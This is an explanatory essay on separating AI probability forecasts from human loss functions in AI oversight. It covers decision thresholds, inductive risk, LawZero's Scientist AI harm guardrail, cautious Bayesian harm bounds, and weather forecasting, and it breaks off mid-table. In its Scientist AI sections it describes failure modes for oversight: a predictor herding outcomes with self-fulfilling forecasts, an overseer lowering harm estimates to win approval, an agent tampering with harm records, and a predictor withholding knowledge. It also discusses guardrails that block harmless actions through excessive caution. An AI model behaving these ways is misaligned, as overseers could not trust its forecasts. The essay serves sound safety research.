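# Separating Probabilities from Utilities in AI Oversight: AI Forecasts and Human Loss Functions

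## How probabilities from an AI and utilities from people combine into a decision

The separation of probabilities from utilities is a proposed way of sharing a decision between an AI system and people. The AI gives the probability of each possible outcome under each available action, people state how good or bad each outcome would be, and a short calculation combines the two to rank the actions. AI safety researchers have taken up the idea because AI systems increasingly do work that the people responsible for them cannot check, and one response is to have another AI check it. This second AI, called an overseer, assesses the actions or answers of other systems (or of people) before they take effect. If the division holds, the overseer supplies only forecasts, and people still judge what matters.

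The rule for combining probabilities with utilities comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The debate over who should supply each goes back to the 1950s, when philosophers of science disagreed about whether scientists should accept hypotheses or only report their probabilities.

### Outcomes, losses and expected loss

Someone first has to list what could happen. That list is the outcome space, and its entries must form a partition: they may not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them comes true. A probability distribution gives each entry a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A loss function gives each entry a number of a different sort, for how bad it would be. (A utility function measures how good instead. Flip the sign and one becomes the other.) The expected loss of an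 action is the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times loss:

$$EL(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, L(o)$$

The AI supplies every P(o | a), the probability of outcome o if someone takes action a. People supply L(o), the loss in each outcome. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works an example about a long walk, an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain, with two alternative sets of utilities. Subtract each utility from 10 to get a loss, give one set to a walker called Ada and the other to a walker called Ben, and the result is this:

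| | Loss if it rains (0.6) | Loss if it stays dry (0.4) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada takes the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ada leaves it at home | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben takes the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben leaves it at home | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |

Ada should take the umbrella and Ben should leave it, even though they accept the same forecast and rank the outcomes in the same order, from dry without an umbrella to dry with one to wet. They differ only in how strongly they prefer each outcome to the next. The formula therefore needs the strength of people's preferences as well as their ranking.

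The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way to get these numbers, suggested by Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An interviewer offers the person a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and adjusts the odds until the person would just as soon have the middle outcome for certain. For Ada, this happens when the chance of a soaking is 1/2, and for Ben when it is 2/3. However, the method can't put Ada's and Ben's numbers on a common scale, because two people can agree about every gamble even if one finds the worst outcome a torment and the other finds it a nuisance. When one loss function has to serve many people, somebody must decide, without help from any forecast, how to weigh their losses against each other.

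The "given a" in P(o | a) can also be read in two ways, and philosophers dispute which one the formula should use. One reading counts everything that choosing the action is evidence for, and the other counts only what the action would cause. For example, rain is more common on days when people carry umbrellas, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't prevent rain. The distinction matters for an overseer whose forecasts guide action, because a model can learn which actions are associated with harm without learning which ones cause it.

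### The decision threshold

Many decisions reduce to taking a precaution or not taking it. Suppose the precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. With the precaution, the expected loss is C whatever happens. Without it, the expected loss is p times L. The precaution is worth taking when C is smaller than pL, which is to say when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

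In the cost-loss model, the decision threshold is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model back to Ångström in 1922 and gives ice on the road as a typical hazard. In an example by Palmer and Richardson in *Decisions, decisions…!*, the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

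Suppose gritting a road costs 1,000 euros, and an icy night without grit costs 10,000 euros in accidents on a busy mountain road and 2,000 euros on a farm lane. Tonight's forecast gives a 0.3 chance of ice. The expected loss from doing nothing is 3,000 euros on the mountain road, so the manager should send the truck, but only 600 euros on the lane, so the farmer should not grit. Gritting is worthwhile when the chance of ice is above 0.1 on the mountain road and above 0.5 on the lane. Neither person has misread the forecast, and a better forecaster would lead them to the same decision only if the probability fell below 0.1 or rose above 0.5.

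The same rule applies to Ada and Ben if each measures losses relative to a dry walk without an umbrella. Carrying an umbrella is a loss of 5 for Ada and 4 for Ben, and in rain it prevents a loss of 10 for Ada and 6 for Ben. Their thresholds are therefore 0.5 and about 0.67, so the 0.6 chance of rain is above Ada's threshold and below Ben's. If a precaution prevents only part of the loss, only that part goes in the denominator. For example, grit that prevents half the damage on the mountain road has a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

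### Rudner, Jeffrey and the polio vaccine

In philosophy, this idea starts with Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. We would want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of stamped belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

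Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rudner concluded that scientists take this risk as part of doing science, and so make value judgments as scientists, whether or not they notice. Statisticians make such a judgment when they choose a significance level. Choosing the 5 per cent level means tolerating a certain rate of error, which the data don't determine.

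He anticipated the objection that the scientist only determines how probable the hypothesis is and leaves others to decide whether to accept it. He replied that determining that the probability is p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting any hypothesis takes value judgments.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that scientists must make value judgments if their job is to accept hypotheses, but denied that this is their job. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a lot of polio vaccine and finds no active virus, which gives some definite probability to the hypothesis that the whole lot is good. Jeffrey argued that we can't say whether that probability is high enough to accept the hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. It is presumably for children, but it might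 be for pet monkeys, and a probability high enough to justify inoculating a monkey might not justify inoculating a child.

Suppose the chance of live virus in the lot is 1 in 1,000, and the veterinarian would refuse the vaccine at a chance of 1 in 100, the physician at 1 in 100,000. If the laboratory accepts the hypothesis that the lot is free of live virus, it misleads the physician, but rejecting it would deprive the monkeys of a vaccine that their vet would rightly use. Adopting the strictest standard that any user could want would be wrong for everybody with less at stake. Jeffrey left the scientist two options, which were to report one probability to both users so that each can decide by their own utilities, or to make a separate decision for each use. For a scientific law, which bears on countless choices, he thought it meaningless to talk of how bad a mistaken acceptance would be.

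He acknowledged that the proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, which he did not claim to have, and that it would be hard to carry out even with one. He also acknowledged that it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He answered Rudner's objection by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. But he counted the objection among the most serious he faced, and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to the probabilistic view of science.

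Jeffrey's argument against giving every user the same verdict is stronger than his case for giving them a probability instead. The rule p > C/L is enough to show that a single verdict cannot suit users with different thresholds. It does not show that anyone can arrive at p without making value judgments along the way. Later philosophers, such as Steele in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, have attacked the picture of advice that this second claim supports.

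Computer scientists have since given Jeffrey's single probability a formal counterpart. Gopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, define an omnipredictor as a function that assigns each case a probability. For every loss function in some broad class, a simple rule must turn that probability into a choice whose expected loss is almost as small as the best that a given set of rival rules could achieve. For a precaution, the rule is to compare p with C/L. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) explains that a decision-maker can therefore train one model first and choose a loss function later, without retraining. But the guarantee is relative to the chosen rivals, and it concerns a yes-or-no outcome fixed before training. The physician and the vet can change loss functions freely, but the guarantee doesn't cover a side effect that the model never predicted.

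### Why an AI would get only the forecasting half

After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can compare them with what happened and check calibration, for instance whether ice formed on about 30 per cent of the nights to which the forecaster gave a probability of 0.3. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected grade when they state the probability they actually believe. The grader does not need to understand how the forecaster reached its figures, which matters a great deal when the forecaster is more capable than its judges. Palmer and Richardson point out that users can also wait a season and then assess whether the forecasts were valuable for their own decisions.

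No later event can confirm or refute a value judgment, such as an AI's report that ten thousand headaches are worse than one broken leg. People can only compare the report with their own judgment, which is what they hoped to preserve. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states, "Beliefs answer to what is true, goals to what is good." LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, takes as a design principle that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail in LawZero's proposed Scientist AI that predicts the probability of harm and withholds an output when that prediction passes a threshold.

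Forecasts are hard to score in the cases where oversight most needs scores. If an AI overseer gives a 20 per cent chance that an action will do damage, and people block the action, nobody learns whether it would have done damage, so the forecast can't be scored. Rare catastrophes also provide few outcomes to score forecasts against. A good record on frequent, visible events is only indirect evidence that the overseer's forecasts are reliable for blocked actions and rare catastrophes.

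### What people do with their half

People can write a loss function in advance, and a program can then compute the expected loss of every action and choose the action with the lowest, as often as needed and without supervision. The loss function therefore has to be right before the program runs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, illustrates the difficulty with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold also applied to his food and his daughter. The paper argues that a foolproof specification of what is unacceptable could require listing an exponentially large number of behaviours. It gives the example of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases, an innocent-looking goal that an AI could achieve perfectly by eliminating all life.

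Alternatively, people can choose among the outcome distributions the AI shows them without writing down a loss function. Jeffrey's physician, for example, could look at the probability and decide about this child. People may also object to a harm when they see it in a forecast, even if they would never have thought to include it in a loss function. The drawback is that a person has to look at every decision, and fast systems make many of them.

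For a perfectly consistent chooser the two arrangements come to the same thing. If the road manager grits at 0.12 and not at 0.08, the threshold must lie between, and enough choices of this kind would reveal the whole loss function. Real people are not so obliging. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. Write u for the utility of each sum. The preference for the certain 2,400 requires that

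$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and the preference for the 33 per cent chance requires exactly the reverse. No utility function over these sums of money fits both choices.

So people who choose directly can express a preference that no advance list of losses over the same outcomes could contain. That preference may reflect a real loss that the list left out, since getting nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars could hurt more than getting nothing in a long shot. It may also be a plain mistake, which direct choice would leave uncorrected. One repair is to list "nothing, after refusing a sure thing" as a separate outcome. The formula then fits the choices, but only because the outcome space has changed, and with enough such changes one could make almost any pattern of choices look consistent.

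### Three difficulties

Before the AI produces any probabilities, someone must decide which outcomes to list, and that requires a judgment about what matters. Outcomes left off the list don't enter the formula, and an outcome described too broadly has no single correct loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of drinking lemonade at the weekend, which is worth more in hot weather than in cold, so the description of the outcome has to include the weather.

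The expected loss may also be too hard to compute. An action with 30 yes-or-no consequences has over a billion possible combinations, and each needs a probability and a loss. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms, held that the theory is valid only in "small worlds". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains these as worlds where it is always feasible to consider the possible consequences of an action before taking it. An overseer of capable AI systems would seldom work in such a world.

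The wording of the options may also introduce value judgments. People may choose differently when told that 90 in 100 patients survive an operation than when told that 10 in 100 die, although the two statements are equivalent. Psychologists call this a framing effect. An AI that describes the distributions people choose among could therefore influence their choice without misstating any probability.

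## Scientist AI: a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm

LawZero is designing Scientist AI as an overseer that forecasts harm without favouring any outcome. Bengio and colleagues trace the problems of current language models to their training. The models first learn to imitate text written by people with goals, and developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like. Either step can produce a model that steers people towards outcomes nobody asked for. If such a model were the overseer, it might lower its estimates of harm to get an action approved. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach reduces the problem of safety to that of training an honest system.

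*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presents a specification with proofs and reports no trained system. It gives requirements for the first step, data processing, but no algorithm.

### Sorting facts from claims

In that first step, a program converts every source into records. A record may state something as fact only if it reports a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. The program records everything else as a claim somebody made, with the speaker, venue and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text, whereas Scientist AI's dataset would contain only the true statement that the FAQ made this claim in 2025. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as teaching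 the system to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true".

Most human knowledge would enter the dataset as claims, so the predictor needs a way to infer facts from them. Whenever the dataset records that someone asserted X, a component called the Explainer must propose "X is true" as one possible explanation, along with any others it generates. The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the records. For example, a compound's toxicity could explain a laboratory report, a lawsuit and a product recall, while the laboratory's desire for publicity would explain only the report. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor factual explanations for this reason once there is enough data, but they list this as an assumption to test.

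The target of training is a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with a prior, which gives each candidate theory of the world a probability before any data arrive and favors theories with short descriptions. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by the probability the theory assigned to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The posterior fixes a single probability for every question the system can express. Nobody can compute it exactly for theories of the whole world, so a neural network approximates it. In the Scientist AI proposal, the network's answers are honest if they depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on any preference about the answers' effects, though honest answers can still be wrong.

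### Training that ignores consequences

The predictor has to forecast the consequences of actions, including publishing its own forecasts. But the training procedure must never score, rank or select a predictor for what its answers bring about. This excludes reinforcement learning on later outcomes and less obvious feedback, such as training five versions and keeping the one whose published forecasts led to the best outcomes. Engineers may add observed outcomes to the dataset for a later training run as ordinary records.

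Rewarding accuracy alone would not be enough, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues give a toy example in which a marker moves one step left or right along a number line. If the predictor publishes a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, that becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate. The predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and its forecasts would still pass any calibration test.

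The formal requirement, consequence-invariance, forbids this. If the prior is symmetric between left and right, the predictor's pull at any position must be equal and opposite to its pull at the mirror position. Herding towards +5 breaks that symmetry, but the paper acknowledges that herding towards 0 does not. The requirement therefore gives no protection against herding towards a target that is its own mirror image.

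In deployment, the software around the predictor (the scaffold) must sometimes choose among several forecasts that would each be accurate if published. For example, publishing a 5 per cent probability of a bank run might keep depositors calm, while publishing 90 per cent might lead them to withdraw their money. The scaffold must choose by explicit, audited criteria, and one criterion allowed under the proposal is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. A value judgment then determines which probability is published, even though the criterion seems sensible.

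### The guardrail and the safety bound

Developers specify a harmful event H, a statement that will turn out true or false. Before the system releases an output, the guardrail gets two probabilities of H from the predictor, one if the system releases the output and one if it abstains. It compares them as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is logit p = ln(p/(1−p)):

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{abstain})$$

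If Δ reaches a threshold α, the guardrail withholds the output. An output that doubles the odds of harm has a Δ of about 0.69, whether it raises the probability from one in a million to two in a million or from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training goes wrong and yields a predictor that lets harmful plans through. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment and compared with permanent silence, by more than a second threshold, called A<sub>safe</sub>. Now sort all the predictors that training could produce into bands by training loss, which here measures distance from the posterior and has nothing to do with the losses people assign to outcomes. Let R<sub>shell</sub> be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, and C<sub>bad</sub>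 the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If at most one predictor in a trillion were dangerous in any band, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The inequality follows from the definitions in a few lines. Showing that the two numbers are small is the hard part, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

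Their case for a small R<sub>shell</sub> is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They call independence a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't assume it, but this figure depends on it completely. A predictor that mistook emotional dependence on the chatbot for a sign of recovery could make all 10,000 errors, so the share would depend on how common that one mistake is. They reply that such a systematic misreading would conflict with other evidence about what the words mean, and so would raise the training loss. They also concede that the argument weakens if the harmful errors raise the training loss only slightly.

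The case for a small C<sub>bad</sub> seems stronger the more fully engineers can keep consequences out of training, since training would then lead to dangerous predictors only by accident. The paper also proposes testing whether dangerous predictors are rare by training from many random starting points and searching for them among predictors with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none would not prove it.

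The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of H, so it does not count hazards that the data don't reveal. The paper therefore separately assumes that the guardrail would be safe enough if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. It excludes misuse by people, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the predictor, interactions among several predictors, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also warns that many releases, each with a risk below α, could add up to a large risk.

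### The most cautious plausible theory

An earlier result deals with errors about a single action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Taking the highest estimate of harm never underestimates it, because one of the estimates is correct, while averaging can underestimate it if the other members' estimates are too low. Since real theories are not equally plausible, the mathematical version takes the highest estimate among theories that are plausible enough.

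The first case assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If the prior gave the true theory some positive probability, the posterior eventually concentrates on it. After some finite number of observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance under the theory for which posterior probability times predicted chance of harm is largest. The proof doesn't establish how many observations this takes.

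An agent's observations are usually not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the paper ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. (This α is different from the guardrail threshold.) If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is never below the true chance of harm, at any time and for any action. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior cannot rise in expectation. This means, for example, that the true theory's posterior has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior.

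Here is how the choice of α can matter for one proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 2% |
| C | 0.08 | 40% |
| D | 0.02 | 90% |

The average, weighted by posterior probability, is 6.2 per cent. With α at 0.1, only A and B remain and the estimate is 2 per cent. On the same evidence, the estimate is 40 per cent with α at 0.05 and 90 per cent with α at 0.01. Whoever sets α is deciding how many harmless actions to block in order to avoid missing a harmful one. This is Rudner's inductive risk again, and here it affects the estimate that the AI reports.

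It also makes the number misleading for calculating an expected loss. The 40 per cent is the chance of harm according to a theory with a posterior probability of 8 per cent. Multiplying it by a loss that already reflects the severity of the harm would count caution twice. The 2026 design is cleaner because its guardrail uses an estimate of the full posterior and puts the extra caution into the threshold. Bengio had earlier suggested, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the stricter policy of rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm.

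### The exploding bandit

The 2024 paper tests these ideas on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms has ten random yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The agent starts with equal confidence in all of them and updates after every pull. If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms that pay the most are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety.

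An episode lasts up to 25 pulls. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above a limit C. Over 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that used the posterior average and with one that used the true theory, which the others did not have.

The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions when C was small enough, but many when C was 0.1. A 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion, so a guardrail with perfect probabilities can still fail if the threshold is badly chosen. The averaging guardrail also prevented explosions at small C and allowed many at larger C, generally with less reward than the cheating one. The results of the rule for dependent data varied with α. It rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, and the agent often died. When α was near 0, it rejected almost everything,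 even at high C, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as the averaging guardrail. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold here, was about as conservative as the rule for dependent data at low α.

So the cautious rules were safer but gave up most of the reward. The formal guarantee requires even more caution than the middle settings, since 95 per cent confidence with 1,024 equally likely theories needs an α below 0.00005. At large α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem promised, but mostly for the safer arms, and it usually underestimated the risk for arms with a true 50 per cent chance of exploding. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists excessive caution first among its open problems.

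### What a threshold leaves out

An office assistant's guardrail might block any output with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, defined as any loss the company did not agree to. The assistant might propose a reminder that has a 2 per cent chance of annoying a client, which would cost the company 100 euros. It might also propose a clean-up script that has a 0.5 per cent chance of wiping the customer records, which would cost 100,000 euros. The guardrail would block the reminder, whose expected loss is 2 euros, and allow the script, whose expected loss is 500 euros.

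To make the right decisions possible, someone must add a severity for each harm and a value for each output. Blocking an output loses its value, so that value is C in the C/L rule. If the reminder and the script are each worth 10 euros, the threshold is 10 per cent for the reminder and 0.01 per cent for the script, and the guardrail should reverse both decisions. If the script would save 1,000 euros, its threshold rises to 1 per cent and it should run. Developers could define separate harmful events for minor and major harms, each with its own threshold, but that would still leave out the benefits, which differ between outputs.

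Log-odds make the threshold harder to interpret. If the background risk is 1 in 10,000, a 1 per cent threshold corresponds to an α of about 4.6. If the background risk is 1 per cent, the same α allows any output that keeps the risk below about 50 per cent. Expected loss depends on how much probability an output adds, and this α allows an increase of about 1 percentage point in the first case and 49 in the second. Bengio and colleagues restrict their analysis to settings where abstaining is the conservative option, and say that thresholds need separate analysis where abstaining is risky.

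People also decide what happens when an AI abstains. Suppose a parent asks a medical assistant what to do for a child who has swallowed some tablets. The chance of serious injury is 40 per cent if the assistant abstains and 10 per cent if it answers, so answering greatly reduces the risk. But suppose the hospital has arranged for a nurse to take over whenever the assistant abstains, and the nurse would reduce the risk to 5 per cent. The same answer now doubles the risk compared with abstaining, and a strict guardrail should block it. The verdict changes because the hospital has provided a nurse, even though the probability of injury given the answer is 10 per cent in both cases.

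### Who defines the harm

Bengio and colleagues say that people should decide which events count as harmful, because the choice is normative. Their examples include an AI escaping human oversight, a concentration of resources "beyond a specified threshold" and severe mental-health harm to N users, where someone still has to set the threshold and N. Bengio suggests that a democratic process, or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, could clarify in ordinary language which harms matter. He advises against having people label examples, because an AI could too easily overfit them.

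The authors argue that the definition of H need not be perfect. They write that a definition that could withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, but that nothing trains the predictor to avoid H, so the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is a good reply for the predictor, but a much weaker one once the guardrail oversees a capable agent. If the agent proposes 1,000 plans and the guardrail blocks 999, the plan that gets through may be the one whose harm the developers forgot to include in the definition. The 2024 paper raises the similar problem of ensuring that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimate itself.

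The choice of H also affects training, because the design requires a minimum share of training questions to be about H. This requirement influences where a predictor with limited computation best matches the target posterior, though it doesn't change the posterior itself. A harm that nobody named may therefore have a less accurate forecast as well as no threshold.

### Whether harm can be a question of fact

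Scientist AI is designed to avoid taking sides on contested moral claims by recording them as things people said. The record "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false regardless of one's views on ethics, as is a record that someone called red the best colour. The promise of accuracy covers only claims with a determinate truth value, and there is no guarantee that Scientist AI would converge on moral truth.

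But the guardrail needs the probability of H as a fact about the world, and "harm" is partly a moral word. Developers could replace it with a description, such as "the user goes to hospital within 30 days". Whether that happens is a factual question, but the developers have made a value judgment by leaving out every other kind of harm. They could instead ask whether a panel of people would call the result harmful. That is a factual question about what people would say, so the forecast would include their prejudices and oversights, even though the reason for separating claims from facts was to get away from what people would say.

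Under the Scientist AI proposal, the guardrail would keep the ordinary word "harm" and let its posterior cover several interpretations of the word. Suppose an assistant drafts a letter in which a woman breaks off contact with her father. If harm means that she ends up worse off, its probability is 10 per cent. If it means that anyone gets hurt, its probability is 95 per cent. Two predictors can agree about everything that will happen to the woman and her father and still return different probabilities of harm. One that gives the two readings weights of 0.7 and 0.3 returns about 36 per cent, and one that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 returns about 19 per cent.

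The weights determine how much the father counts, which a loss function should do. The predictor would infer the weights from how people write, so nobody would have chosen them. A conservative policy of blocking whenever any plausible reading predicts harm avoids the weights, but it lets a single reading block an action. It would be better for the guardrail to report 10 per cent and 95 per cent separately and let a person decide which reading applies.

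### What a sentence means to the predictor

Even a purely descriptive sentence may not mean the same thing to the predictor as it does to people. The 2024 paper describes two theories of the harm data, one in which H is true when harm has occurred and another in which H is true when someone has recorded harm. As long as every record is correct, no observation can favour either theory, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. If the recording ever fails, the evidence shifts towards the recorded-harm theory, which is the wrong one, because the data come from the records. An agent that could falsify records might then do harm while the predictor forecast none.

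As a remedy, the paper proposes making α small enough that both theories stay in the cautious set, and counting tampering with the records as harm. The theory about actual harm can then trigger a block before the first act of tampering. Averaging over theories instead would weaken the warning in proportion to the weight of the theory about records.

Alignment researchers call the general difficulty the pointers problem. People care about things like health and freedom, which are parts of their own picture of the world, and no instrument measures them directly. A model might predict every instrument's readings perfectly and still contain nothing that corresponds to health or freedom. Even if the model does contain the right concept, its answers may not reflect what it represents internally, which is the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

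The authors answer that the rest of language limits what a statement can mean. A statement has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with measurements, and with claims by many people in many places, so a predictor that gave it a deviant meaning would need a more complicated model to explain the same data. They propose tests with paraphrases, contradictions, and pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim. Such tests would catch many failures (a later section covers how coherent language models' probabilities are now). But a predictor could pass the paraphrase and translation tests while treating "the patient was harmed" as a statement about the hospital's records in both English and French. The best evidence against that confusion would be cases where the records differed from the facts, and human text describes many of these, including frauds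 and cover-ups. There may be no such cases for a new kind of harm that only an advanced AI could cause.

Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could have latent knowledge, meaning beliefs that never surface in its explanations. They maintain that their safety argument doesn't need a full solution to this problem, because a hidden process would still have to produce coordinated errors, which the bound covers. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, says that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. But withholding can be enough to make a guardrail fail. Suppose a certain type of action causes harm once in 1,000 cases and the threshold is 1 per cent. A predictor that gives this usual rate, and leaves out what it has learned about a particular action, will let that action through.

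### Whether the true theory is on the list

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted online, argues that the guarantee depends entirely on this assumption. Verifying it would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the bound. The critique also claims that if the assumption fails, not even an approximate guarantee remains.

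That criticism is slightly too strong. With independent data, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory overall may be badly wrong about a rare harm, so the bound on harm doesn't follow. In an example from the paper, a coin is fair, but the system considers only the theory that it favours heads and the theory that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and in the other.

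Bengio proposes to avoid the problem by including every theory that a computer program can express, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. This makes it very likely that the true theory is among them. However, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write has a prior of around 10<sup>−301</sup>, and α must be smaller still. The cautious set would then include almost any theory that the data had not all but ruled out, and some of those would predict disaster from almost any action.

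A neural network may also miss a plausible theory. Bengio considers this the most serious kind of approximation error, because a network that samples theories from its own estimates will rarely sample one to which it wrongly assigns almost no probability. As a partial remedy, he proposes having the system read the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have also missed. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives practical and theoretical reasons to doubt that the method would work, and argues that even if it did, it could lead to the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

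Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides the work similarly. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, a world model predicts what would happen, a safety specification says which states are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. These correspond respectively to the posterior, the harmful event and the guardrail in Scientist AI. Dalrymple wants a stronger check, in which a neural network constructs a mathematical proof that the probability of harm stays below a certain level under every plausible hypothesis. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, took up this line of research in its Safeguarded AI programme. A proof would rule out the possibility that the search for a cautious theory had missed one. It would not show that the world model is right, and people would still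 have to write the specification.

### One threshold for everyone

A company that deploys the guardrail will normally choose one harmful event and one α for a whole product, so Jeffrey's objection to a single verdict on the vaccine applies here too. A pharmacist and a depressed teenager may ask the same question about a dangerous dose, with very different losses at stake. Context can help, because the predictor may give the pharmacist's request a lower probability of harm, but it doesn't help two patients who face the same risk and disagree about whether the information is worth that risk. When the guardrail withholds an answer, it replaces the probability with a "no prediction" symbol, so neither patient gets the number that would let them decide for themselves.

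For risks that fall mainly on the user, the system could report the probability and let each user apply their own threshold. Individual thresholds are unsuitable for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic, because the person asking would bear only a tiny part of the loss. A common threshold is defensible in such cases, but somebody has to decide how to weigh the people who might fall ill against the researchers who would lose a useful answer.

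## Weather forecasts: one set of probabilities for users with different losses

A weather service publishes one probability of ice, and road managers, fruit growers and airports each compare it with their own threshold for acting. The service doesn't need to know how much harm ice would do to any of them. Jeffrey wanted the vaccine laboratory to work this way, and the arrangement works best in weather forecasting.

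### What a forecast is worth to each user

Suppose ice forms on 100 of 1,000 winter nights, and a model gives these probabilities:

| Stated chance of ice | Nights | Icy nights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 |
| 1.3% | 750 | 10 |

The model is calibrated but far from certain. The road manager from the earlier example grits above 10 per cent and the farmer above 50 per cent. With gritting at 1,000 euros and an untreated icy night at 10,000 and 2,000 euros respectively, their total expenses over the 1,000 nights, in thousands of euros, are:

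| | Mountain road | Farm lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No forecast | 1,000 | 200 |
| The model's probabilities | 350 | 180 |
| A warning whenever the chance is above 10% | 350 | 270 |
| A warning whenever the chance is above 50% | 500 | 180 |
| Perfect forecast | 100 | 100 |

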